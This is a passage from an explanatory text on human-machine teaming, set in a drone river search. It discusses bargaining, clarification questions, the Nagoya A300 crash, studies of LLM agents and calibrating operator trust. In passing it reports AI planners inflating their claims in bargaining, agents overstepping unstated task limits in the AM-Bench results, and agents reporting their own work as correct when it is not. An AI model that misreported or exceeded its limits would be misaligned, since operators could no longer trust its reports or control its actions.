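If the manager announces the island first, drone A wins it with a bid of 4. Drone B then has to search the pond, which brings the total to 16 minutes. If they had swapped tasks, the total would have been 10. The manager can avoid this by announcing both tasks together and comparing combinations, though the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tasks.

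The award message can also get lost, so the winner should confirm it, as with any change of plan. If no confirmation arrives, the manager should announce the task again.

### Bargaining between two agencies

In a contract net, the manager assumes each bid is truthful. That is reasonable when every drone serves the same operator, but less so when the drones belong to agencies with different priorities. Suppose the police and the fire service each send a drone, and their planners score three joint plans. If the agencies can't agree on one, each drone flies alone and gets a result worth 2 to its agency.

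John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution picks the plan with the largest product of gains over this fallback. The last column shows what happens if the fire service's planner falsely claims it could get 5.5 alone.

| Plan | Value to police | Value to fire service | Product with true fallbacks | Product with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 × 1 = 6 | Ruled out, since 3 is less than 5.5 |
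| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 |

The second plan wins if all the reports are honest. The false claim makes the third plan win instead, so the fire service gains 3 points and the police lose 3.

One reason to multiply the gains rather than add them is that the agencies may use different scales. If the fire service scored plans out of 100 instead of 10, its gains and all the products would be ten times larger, so the ranking of plans would stay the same. If the gains were added, the same change would give the fire service's preferences much more weight.

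The product does not protect against misreporting. The fire service could get its favourite plan by claiming any fallback above 5 and below 9. If both agencies tried this and each claimed 6.5, no plan would satisfy both, and each would end up with 2 instead of 6. Misreporting need not be deliberate. A planner tuned to maximise its own agency's score could come to inflate its claims by itself, and an outdated estimate would have the same effect.

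The simplest defence is to calculate each fallback from data that both sides can check, such as position and charge. A more ambitious defence is mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules that lead self-interested parties with private information to a good joint result. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, recommend it for AI systems but note that the classical theory assumes a static, centralised setting. That assumption does not hold for two drones with failing radio links and a changing search area. If one commander is in charge of both agencies, she can avoid the bargaining by giving both planners the same scores.

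### A machine that stays unsure of the goal

People often state their goals badly, and a machine that takes their words as final may carry out the wrong plan. Alternatively, the machine can stay uncertain about a person's goal and keep learning about it from what she does. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a mathematical model of this approach, a human and a robot play a game together (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is.

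The robot updates its beliefs much as in goal inference, but the human knows the robot is learning, so she can choose her actions to teach it. The robot can also ask her questions. In one example, the two make office supplies, and a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. She first makes two items, then the robot makes a large batch, either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The most efficient way to do a job can therefore be a poor way to show someone what you want.

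The group also ran a simulation in which a robot learned from a demonstration which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of values, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that collected the most reward. An algorithm gave both kinds of demonstration, so the result shows what an ideal teacher could achieve, and real operators may teach less well.

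There are several objections to the model:

- The best solution requires the human and the robot to follow strategies that fit together, as if someone had programmed both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think it may help in training people to teach.
- The human's goal never changes and she always knows it. A rescue operator may not know whether she would rather finish the gorge or search the footbridge until she sees the choice.
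- There is only one human. If the operator and the head of the boat crew want different things, the model gives no way to decide between them.
- People don't always act on what they want. Bertino and colleagues give the example of someone who eats a candy bar but thinks she should go to the gym. A system that only watched her would learn to supply candy.
- The robot defers to the human only while it is uncertain. As in goal inference, it can become confident of a wrong goal if the real one isn't on its list, and it will then see no reason to ask.

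Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later eased one of the technical limits in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method solves the game much faster and lets the designer drop the assumption that the human acts rationally. The last objection seems to me the most serious for a safety engineer. It means that a team can't rely on the machine's uncertainty alone to keep a person in charge, and also needs a fixed rule about who has the final say.

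### When a question is worth the delay

A machine that asked about everything would be useless, so it should ask only when the mistakes this prevents would do more harm, on average, than the wait and the interruption. Suppose the operator radios "search the island next", and there are two islands. Drone B estimates an 80 percent chance that she means the nearer one, and searching the wrong one would waste ten minutes. If it goes to the nearer island without asking, it wastes two minutes on average. If it asks, it hovers for half a minute while she answers, and the interruption takes up another half minute of her time. Asking is better because it uses only one minute in total.

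Whether drone B should guess or ask depends on the circumstances. If it has just gone behind a bend and would have to wait three minutes for the link, guessing is better. If the route to both islands is the same for the first two minutes, it can ask on the way without losing flying time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead values a question by how far the answer shifts the agent's belief towards the user's true goal. Developers can calculate this only when they already know the goal, as in training or testing. The measure also does not account for whether the answer would change what the agent does. If drone B would fly the same route to search either island, an answer could remove all its doubt about the goal without changing its route.

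### The Nagoya accident

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya in Japan with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the lever that selects a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off.

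Thirteen seconds later both autopilots were on, although the voice recording contains no clear announcement that anyone was engaging them. The go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots' goal was to climb, while the crew still meant to land. The captain twice warned the first officer about the mode.

The first officer pushed the control column forward to bring the nose down, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot countered by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, which is about three times as large as the elevators, to bring the nose up. Within about 18 seconds, the stabiliser was close to its limit. The two inputs partly cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending and the conflict stayed hidden.

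*Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case history from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains why nothing made the conflict between the pilots and the autopilot obvious. Pushing the column with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force disconnected it in the landing and go-around modes. The first officer tried the trim switch, which normally moves the stabiliser, but it had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. The autopilot also turned off the sound that warns of a moving stabiliser. The only remaining signs of the movement were a gauge and a turning wheel on the centre console, outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit.

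The autopilot was off again after about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over at about 510 feet without knowing the stabiliser's position, found that he couldn't get the nose down, and decided to go around after all. His goal now matched the autopilot's earlier goal, but the extra thrust and the tilted stabiliser pitched the nose up to about 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever. The crash killed 264 of the people on board and seriously injured the other seven.

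The FAA describes three earlier incidents in which crews pushed against the autopilot of an A300 or the related A310. In one of them, near Moscow in 1991, the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled repeatedly before the crew recovered it. In 1993 Airbus issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if the pilot pushed hard enough, at least above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the modification but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines put it off until the flight computers next needed repair.

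The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve contributing factors, including the missing modification, the lack of a warning that directly alerted the crew, unclear descriptions in the flight manual, and the crew's poor coordination and understanding of the system. The commission made recommendations on training, but it also wrote that training has limits when people must act under stress in situations they rarely face, and it asked for design changes. By November 1994 the FAA had ordered operators to install the modification within 60 days.

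In terms of the learning model above, the first officer's push was strong evidence that he wanted to descend, but the autopilot corrected it as a disturbance. Fixing this didn't require a machine that infers goals, because a force threshold that worked in every mode and a warning that the pilot and autopilot were opposing each other might well have been enough. Besides joint knowledge of the mode, which the captain had, the crew needed to know that their own actions were making the conflict worse and how to end it.

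### Do language-model agents ask?

People give language-model agents their goals in ordinary words, and they leave things out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for office, coding and tool-use tasks, then let agents built on five leading models from late 2025 question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

How often an agent asked questions depended on both the model and the task. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs on the tool-use tasks and 81 percent on code repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 percent of tool-use runs and 11 percent of code repair runs, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked on code repair. When GPT-5.2 could ask questions, the share of code repairs it solved at least once in three tries rose from 69 to 91 percent. But on the tool-use tasks, it gained less than half as much per question as Sonnet did.

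Pu's group also varied what Sonnet was told about the user. Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions described a user sitting alongside and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its results improved less with the executive, but each question helped more. A sentence about the operator's workload can change how often an agent interrupts her, so a team should test the wording it will use.

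*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levels off or falls as a model asks users more questions, partly because the answers add irrelevant material. In the same study, a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

These studies mostly measure whether the agent finishes the job. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the agent stayed within the task's limits, such as which files it could open. They ran 48 tasks with five models and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and the information it receives), for a total of 20,160 runs. In some runs they made the goal, the background information or the limits ambiguous, and in others they left them out.

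| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the intended limits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 percent | 98.7 percent |
| Goal missing | 13.8 percent | 92.5 percent |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3 percent | 46.6 percent |
| Limits missing | 77.5 percent | 4.7 percent |

Nobody had told the agents about those limits, so the 4.7 percent does not show disobedience. An agent without a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent without limits finishes about as often as before, so nothing in the work prompts a question. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but estimated the value of asking by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. On that estimate, asking would have raised the rate of finishing within the limits from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the limits were missing.

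A person who gives work to such an agent should therefore state the limits first rather than rely on the agent to ask about them. Software outside the agent should enforce any limit that matters for safety. The 98.7 percent result for complete instructions is encouraging, but each run lasted at most five minutes and the tasks were harmless.

### Measuring negotiation

To test negotiation in the river search, evaluators could run 40 trials and plant a conflict in half of them, such as two instructions that drone B can't both follow. The results here are invented:

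| Measure | What the evaluators record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to agreement | Time from the first proposal until everyone affected holds the same plan | Within 45 seconds in 34 of 40 negotiations |
| Conflicts caught before action | Planted conflicts that a member raises before anyone acts on them | 16 of 20 |
| Agreements kept | Agreed plans that members carry out, or openly renegotiate | 31 of 34 |
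| Needless interruptions | Questions whose answers could not have changed what anyone did next | 9 in the 20 trials without a conflict |

Evaluators must count negotiations that never end as failures, since an average over the completed ones would leave them out. Fast agreement can also be misleading, because an operator who accepts every proposal will agree quickly and keep her agreements. The evaluators should therefore include some bad proposals and count how many she rejects.

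The second and fourth measures should be read together because a drone that asked about everything would catch every conflict. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to decide when to ask. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether a question was necessary in about 84 percent of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how often they judged this correctly.

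When an agent doesn't ask, the evaluators should record what it did instead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to vague requests by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. For the river team, a stated assumption works as a proposal if the operator has time to object. If drone B reports "taking 'the island' to mean the nearer one" two minutes before the routes divide, she can correct it without answering a question. If it sends the same message on arrival, the evaluators should count the conflict as missed.

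## Keeping trust in line with reliability

Once the operator and drone B have agreed on an island, she has to decide how much to rely on the drone's report. If the drone reports that the island is empty, she can send the boat crew on immediately or check the images herself first. She doesn't have time to check every image, but if she never checks any, the crew will eventually leave someone behind.

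### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The drone's trustworthiness is how well it does the job under given conditions. The operator's trust is her attitude towards the drone, and her reliance is how she uses its reports. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose.

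In this account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator who distrusts a report may accept it because the boat crew is waiting for an answer. Another may know that the drone is right 95 times in 100 and still check, because checking takes twenty seconds and a mistake could kill someone. Operational trust, meaning a willingness to depend on the machine, lies between the attitude and the action.

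Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the current use fits that intent). An operator who knows only the drone's past performance has little basis for judging how it will do in unfamiliar terrain. If she also knows that its camera detects heat, she can work out that it will do badly among sun-warmed rocks. Trust based on several kinds of information also tends to be more stable than trust based on one.

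Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads people to misuse a machine, and distrust leads them to leave a good one unused. Lee and See cite the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers as a case of disuse.

Trust should match reliability in each situation as well as on average. Suppose the drone finds 98 percent of people in the open and 60 percent of those under trees, and two-thirds of the people it has to find are in the open. Its average is about 85 percent. An operator who trusts it to that degree everywhere is calibrated overall, but trusts it too little in the open and too much under trees. The operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust should differ between a machine's functions and change when conditions do. They also ask for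 resolution, which means that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust.

### What an acceptance rate hides

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that she rejects. Here are invented results for three operators who each review 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right:

| | Operator one | Operator two | Operator three |
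|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 160 | 150 | 150 | 96 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 40 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Accepted overall | 87 percent | 78 percent | 51 percent |
| Over-reliance | 60 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Under-reliance | 6 percent | 6 percent | 40 percent |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The overall acceptance rates of the first two operators differ by only nine points, but operator one accepts four times as many wrong recommendations. Comparing the acceptance rate with the machine's 80 percent accuracy does not help either, because someone who accepted 80 percent of recommendations at random would match that accuracy with an over-reliance of 80 percent.

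The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell right from wrong from how readily she accepts:

d′ = z(share of right ones accepted) − z(share of wrong ones accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. d′ is about 1.3 for operator one (1.53 − 0.25) and about 2.6 for operator two (1.53 + 1.04), and it would be zero for the dice.

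Operator three over-relies as little as operator two, but she is no better than operator one at telling good advice from bad. She rejects more of both. Telling operator one to be more careful may therefore make her behave like operator three. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar result for people supervising software agents that used websites for them. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervision made people less likely to fall for manipulative page designs, but often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

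To calculate any of this, the evaluator must know which recommendations were right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, points out that a record of approvals alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the results before approving them.

The evaluator also needs enough wrong recommendations to estimate how often an operator accepts them. Operator two accepted 6 of 40, so her true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percent. If the machine were right 99 percent of the time, she would have to review about 4,000 recommendations to see 40 wrong ones. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests getting round this with drills that deliberately test whether an organisation's staff over-rely on AI advice. In the river search, a trainer could plant false "no person" reports during exercises. Planting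 them often, though, would probably make the operators more alert than on an ordinary day, so the drill would underestimate their over-reliance.

Whether a wrong acceptance counts as over-reliance can also depend on what the person would have decided alone. Suppose operator two would have made the same mistake unaided in four of her six wrong acceptances. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contrasts a traditional view of over-reliance, which includes every acceptance of wrong advice, with a stricter one, which includes only cases where the advice changed a correct first answer into a wrong one. All six of her acceptances are over-reliance on the traditional view, but only two are on the stricter view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice, nobody can infer whether they relied on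 it.

To measure reliance on advice, researchers often have people answer first, show them the advice, and then count how often they switch. For answers on a scale, they measure how far people move towards the advice, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. But someone who has already committed to an answer is doing a different task from someone who receives a finished report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a multi-step design like this. Twenty also relied on novices, so their results may not generalize well to trained operators.

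### Questionnaires, behaviour, time and pulse

Such tests are laborious, so evaluators look for easier signs of misplaced trust. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared several of these signs in one experiment. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the check. The instructions warned all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

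People found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, so the researchers could see which measures distinguished those cases from the 43 misses.

People's confidence ratings on questionnaires were a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator, averaging 4.14 for defects caught and 3.49 for defects missed. These ratings were informative mainly when the researchers compared ratings from the same person, because people used the scale differently.

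Response time looked much more promising. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But people who found the defect then had to repair it, which probably explains some of the extra time. Experts who know where to look can also answer quickly. An employer who imposed a minimum review time might therefore lengthen reviews without catching more defects.

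The amount of typing and mouse movement was a poor indicator of whether people caught the defect, but pauses were a better one. People spent 62 percent of the time not typing when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading, and 43 percent when they missed it. Software that measures engagement by activity could therefore give low scores to the most careful reviewers.

Eye movements didn't reliably indicate whether a person had caught a defect. People who caught defects fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute overall, but the difference reversed when the researchers compared each person's hits with their own misses. Heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish hits from misses, or even tasks with defects from tasks without. They mostly showed people settling down as the session went on.

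Reliance behaviour shows what a person did but not why. It can still reveal when people are wrong about how they would act. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not.

### Following a robot through smoke

The pilots' response is an example of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (errors of omission).

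For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room. The robot navigated badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Outside the room, the robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used. All 26 followed its directions, including those who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier.

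This doesn't quite show that 26 people made a mistake. Some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still know where the exits are. It is harder to explain the follow-up trials in these ways, because most people still did not leave by the door they had come in through when the robot directed them to a dark room with no visible way out. Those trials were small, so I would take them as evidence that seeing a robot fail once may not stop people under stress from trusting it, rather than as an estimate of how many would follow a faulty robot in a real fire.

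### When explanations help and when they only persuade

One remedy for misplaced trust is to show people more of the machine's reasoning. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, separates transparency, which discloses information, from explanation, which clarifies it. Both can help people judge a recommendation, but they can also make a bad one more convincing.

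*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), a study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues of operators who directed several uncrewed vehicles, supports the hopeful view. A software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, each at a different level of transparency. The lowest level showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added its forecast of the outcome and the uncertainties. In every block, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

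Operators made better choices and trusted the agent more as transparency increased. They took no longer to respond and reported no extra workload. The agent was wrong on more than a third of the missions, so blind acceptance would not have produced the better choices.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people could judge the answers of an agent that browses the web. The agent keeps a trace, a long record of its steps with screenshots. In an early study, people who saw a flowchart of the agent's process recognized only 39 percent of its wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65 percent. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the process had seemed reasonable.

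The researchers then built an improved display around the list, linking each requirement to the evidence in the trace. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

| | Ordinary trace | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
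| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so over-reliance stayed at 46 percent while people became more confident in their mistakes. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but it gives designers no reason to assume one.

The wider evidence is mixed too. Raees and Papangelis classed the effect of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the studies they reviewed, negative in five, and neutral or unclear in six. *Autonomous Research Agents* also describes an experiment in which people examined a model's weaknesses before using it. This was meant to make them more selective about when to rely on the model, but they relied on it less across the board.

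I suspect the difference lies in what people could compare the explanation with. Mercado's operators had outside information that the agent had not taken into account, so they could spot the gap in its reasoning. In Grunde-McLaughlin's display, the marks beside each requirement came from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, which repeated the mistake in a clearer form and could hardly help someone find it.

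This matters for anyone who approves an agent's work from its plan. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what a coding agent will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment also passed their tests. For the river team, the drone's explanation should include something the operator can check independently, such as the image itself and how much of the ground is hidden by leaves.

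### After a failure

People usually trust a machine less after it fails visibly, and designers have tried to win that trust back. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 2023), a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None of these fully restored people's ratings of its trustworthiness. Denials worked worst, and the other three ended up about equally effective.

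It isn't clear that successful trust repair would have been desirable. If the robot is still making the same mistake, a person is right to trust it less, and an apology that restored her trust would do harm. Repair should bring trust back in line with reliability, which may mean less trust than before. After drone B misses someone under a willow, for example, it could report the stretches with similar cover that it has searched since, so that the operator knows which reports to doubt. Once engineers have fixed the fault, new test results would give her a reason to trust it again, which an apology would not.

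Trust lowered by a failure can also rise again before anyone has fixed the system. In Dissanayake's experiment, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and some tasks were harder than others, although the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty. If the difference is real, a single success may be enough to undo the caution that a failure produced.

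### Pilots and the F-16's collision avoidance

Laboratory participants have little at stake and rarely use a system for more than an hour, but fighter pilots have provided evidence from real use. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It can save a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of the ground. It waits until almost the last moment so it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

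Nhut Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed US Air Force pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. In the first year's results, pilots generally trusted the system. They cited its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, and tended to attribute faults to hardware rather than its logic. They also kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. Pilots did not think an activation damaged their reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

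In Lee and See's terms, the pilots had information about performance, process and purpose. The purpose is unusually easy to accept because the system does only one thing, and only when the aircraft would otherwise crash. Few autonomous systems will have such a clear purpose, so a designer shouldn't expect a general-purpose search drone to earn the same trust as quickly.

Interviews can't show whether the pilots' trust was calibrated, and a last-resort system offers few occasions to measure reliance. The display shows pilots when an automatic recovery is approaching, and the researchers found that this cue might change how pilots fly. A pilot who used it to judge how low he could safely go would be over-relying on the system by treating a last resort as a routine guide. Investigators would need flight data from before and after the system arrived to find out whether pilots do this.

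### When the machine has to depend on the person

The collision-avoidance system assesses the flight path and acts when a pilot who was going to pull up should already have done so. It doesn't estimate whether the pilot is competent or awake. Other machines have to make that kind of estimate, because they must decide whether to wait for a person, ask her or hand her a task.

Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, uses the term "artificial trust" for a machine's reasoning about a person's trustworthiness. Whether a person will do a task depends on her competence and her willingness, and her willingness reflects how she weighs the expected gain against the time and effort. A machine can infer competence and willingness from her behaviour, but it can get better information by asking her directly.

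Suppose drone B has half a minute to decide whether a warm shape is a person. Alone, it classifies such shapes correctly 75 percent of the time. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the operator will answer in time, and a 90 percent chance that her answer will be right. If it asks her, and falls back on its own classification when no answer comes, it will be right about 86 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75). If she is talking the boat crew through rapids, the chance of an answer in time might drop to 10 percent. Asking would then interrupt her and raise the drone's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Her availability has changed but her competence has not, and a single trust score would not distinguish the two.

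*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) shows how such a score can go wrong. A humanoid robot calculates its trust as 1 minus the estimated probability of an accident. That probability rises with the number of different warning signs, which include the robot's own slips and human behaviour such as looking away. With three signs it is about 0.8, so trust falls to about 0.2. In a simulated fall, the drop in trust prompted the robot to intervene early. But the score doesn't show whether the robot should steady itself or wait for a distracted worker to look up.

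There are objections to letting machines judge people at all:

- The evidence is ambiguous. An operator who doesn't answer may be inattentive, out of radio range or pulling someone from the water. One of the propositions in Centeio Jorge's thesis is that models of human behaviour have no ground truth.
- The judgement can confirm itself. If the drone stops asking an operator it rates poorly, it gets no new evidence about her, and she gets less practice.
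- A rating can outlive the task. An employer might use it to decide on shifts or dismissals. Centeio Jorge lists social exclusion and inequality among the risks, along with mutual distrust between people and machines.
- A low rating could become a reason to ignore the person, which would undermine the fixed rule about who has the final say.

In one of Centeio Jorge's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences and willingness, but only when the work wasn't critical. In urgent work, they cared most about efficiency.

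I think the objections rule out a general rating of a person's reliability. They are weaker against a narrow estimate of whether she can answer this request now, provided she can see and correct the estimate and the team deletes it after the search. The drone could use the estimate to choose when to ask and whom, but not to take over her decisions.

### Trust between machines

A drone's trust in another drone consists of rules about which messages to act on, such as a message that a stretch is clear. Engineers can inspect and test these rules directly, but they can't use a questionnaire because the drone has no attitude to measure. The rules need to cover identity, track record and permissions.

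Drone B can prove its identity with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature shows that the message was signed with drone B's key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. If the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver had signed its wrong positions, the signatures would still have been valid.

A track record helps keep trust in line with reliability. Suppose drone B has found 18 of 20 dummies in trials. A common cautious estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 19 out of 22, or 86 percent. A drone with no record starts at 50 percent. As with people's trust, the team should keep separate records for open ground and trees, and start new ones after a software update.

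Agreement between machines can also mislead. If two drones each miss 10 percent of the people they pass over and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same person only 1 percent of the time. But if they run the same image software, they may fail on the same people, and the two searches together could still miss nearly 10 percent. A second drone running the same software may therefore provide a less independent check than a human colleague would.

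Permissions limit the damage when past reliability no longer predicts behavior, or when someone steals a key. For example, drone A might accept map updates from drone B but not an order to land. Software agents that pass tasks to one another need an extra rule, because an agent that is only allowed to read a file could ask another to delete it. The second agent should check that both it and the original requester have permission for the task.

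### Training, confidence displays and wider delegation

People can learn where a machine fails only if they see it fail, and they learn this poorly from ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a given failure of a software agent rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible. One likely reason is that people don't remember failures they didn't notice. Training should therefore include silent failures and reveal them afterwards.

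Dissanayake's experiment offers some support for this. After the first three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they caught then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain part of the gain. Detection also rose with programming skill, from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Similarly, someone who knows how to use the drone may still need to know how to search a river to catch its mistakes.

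Military planners also want to build trust through practice. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises key to operators' trust in uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*. But if the aircraft performs perfectly in every exercise, operators won't learn when not to trust it. Whether they act with the machine or only watch it may also matter. Verhagen found initial evidence that joint action leads to more accurate trust calibration.

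Choosing naturally suspicious operators is not a reliable way to ensure that automation failures are caught. Lee and See describe an experiment with automation of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53 percent of its failures, compared with 19 percent for those who scored low.

During the search, the drone can show how confident it is in each report. Engineers should compare the stated confidence with results, as with the drone's forecasts of where people are heading, and do so separately for each kind of ground. Software can report high confidence and still be wrong in conditions that were missing from its training, so "untested under this much leaf cover" may be more useful to the operator than a number. Testers should also check whether the display affects her reliance by seeing if she treats a report marked 60 percent differently from one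 marked 95.

The team can then widen delegation in steps. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), getting the US Air Force's leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new permissions, doctrine and training. For the river team, a permission might require the operator to check every "no person" report from open gravel until the drone has found 59 dummies in a row. By the same reasoning as for the 29 faultless test outages, that would give 95 percent confidence that the drone finds at least 95 percent of dummies. Ordinary searches wouldn't provide this evidence, because most stretches are empty and a drone with a dead camera would be right to report "no person" for nearly all of them.

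After that, she could check one report in five. She would go back to checking every report after a missed person or a software update, and reports from under trees would need a separate test. The software should choose which reports she checks at random. If she chose them herself, she would probably check the ones she already doubted and learn little about the ones she trusted.

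## Testing the whole team

A run of 59 dummies tests the drone's camera on open gravel. The tests for the four requirements are similarly narrow, and a team could pass them all and still search badly. In the joint-knowledge test, the operator only has to mark the searched stretches on a blank map. In a real search, she needs the same knowledge while the boat crew is calling, drone A is overdue and she has an image to check.

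Testing the four requirements separately also reveals little about how often the team meets all of them at once. Suppose each requirement holds in 90 percent of searches. If the lapses are unrelated, all four hold in 66 percent of searches (0.9⁴). If no two lapses ever fall in the same search, all four hold in 60 percent. If the lapses always coincide, all four hold in 90 percent, but in the remaining searches they all fail together, probably when the team is busiest.

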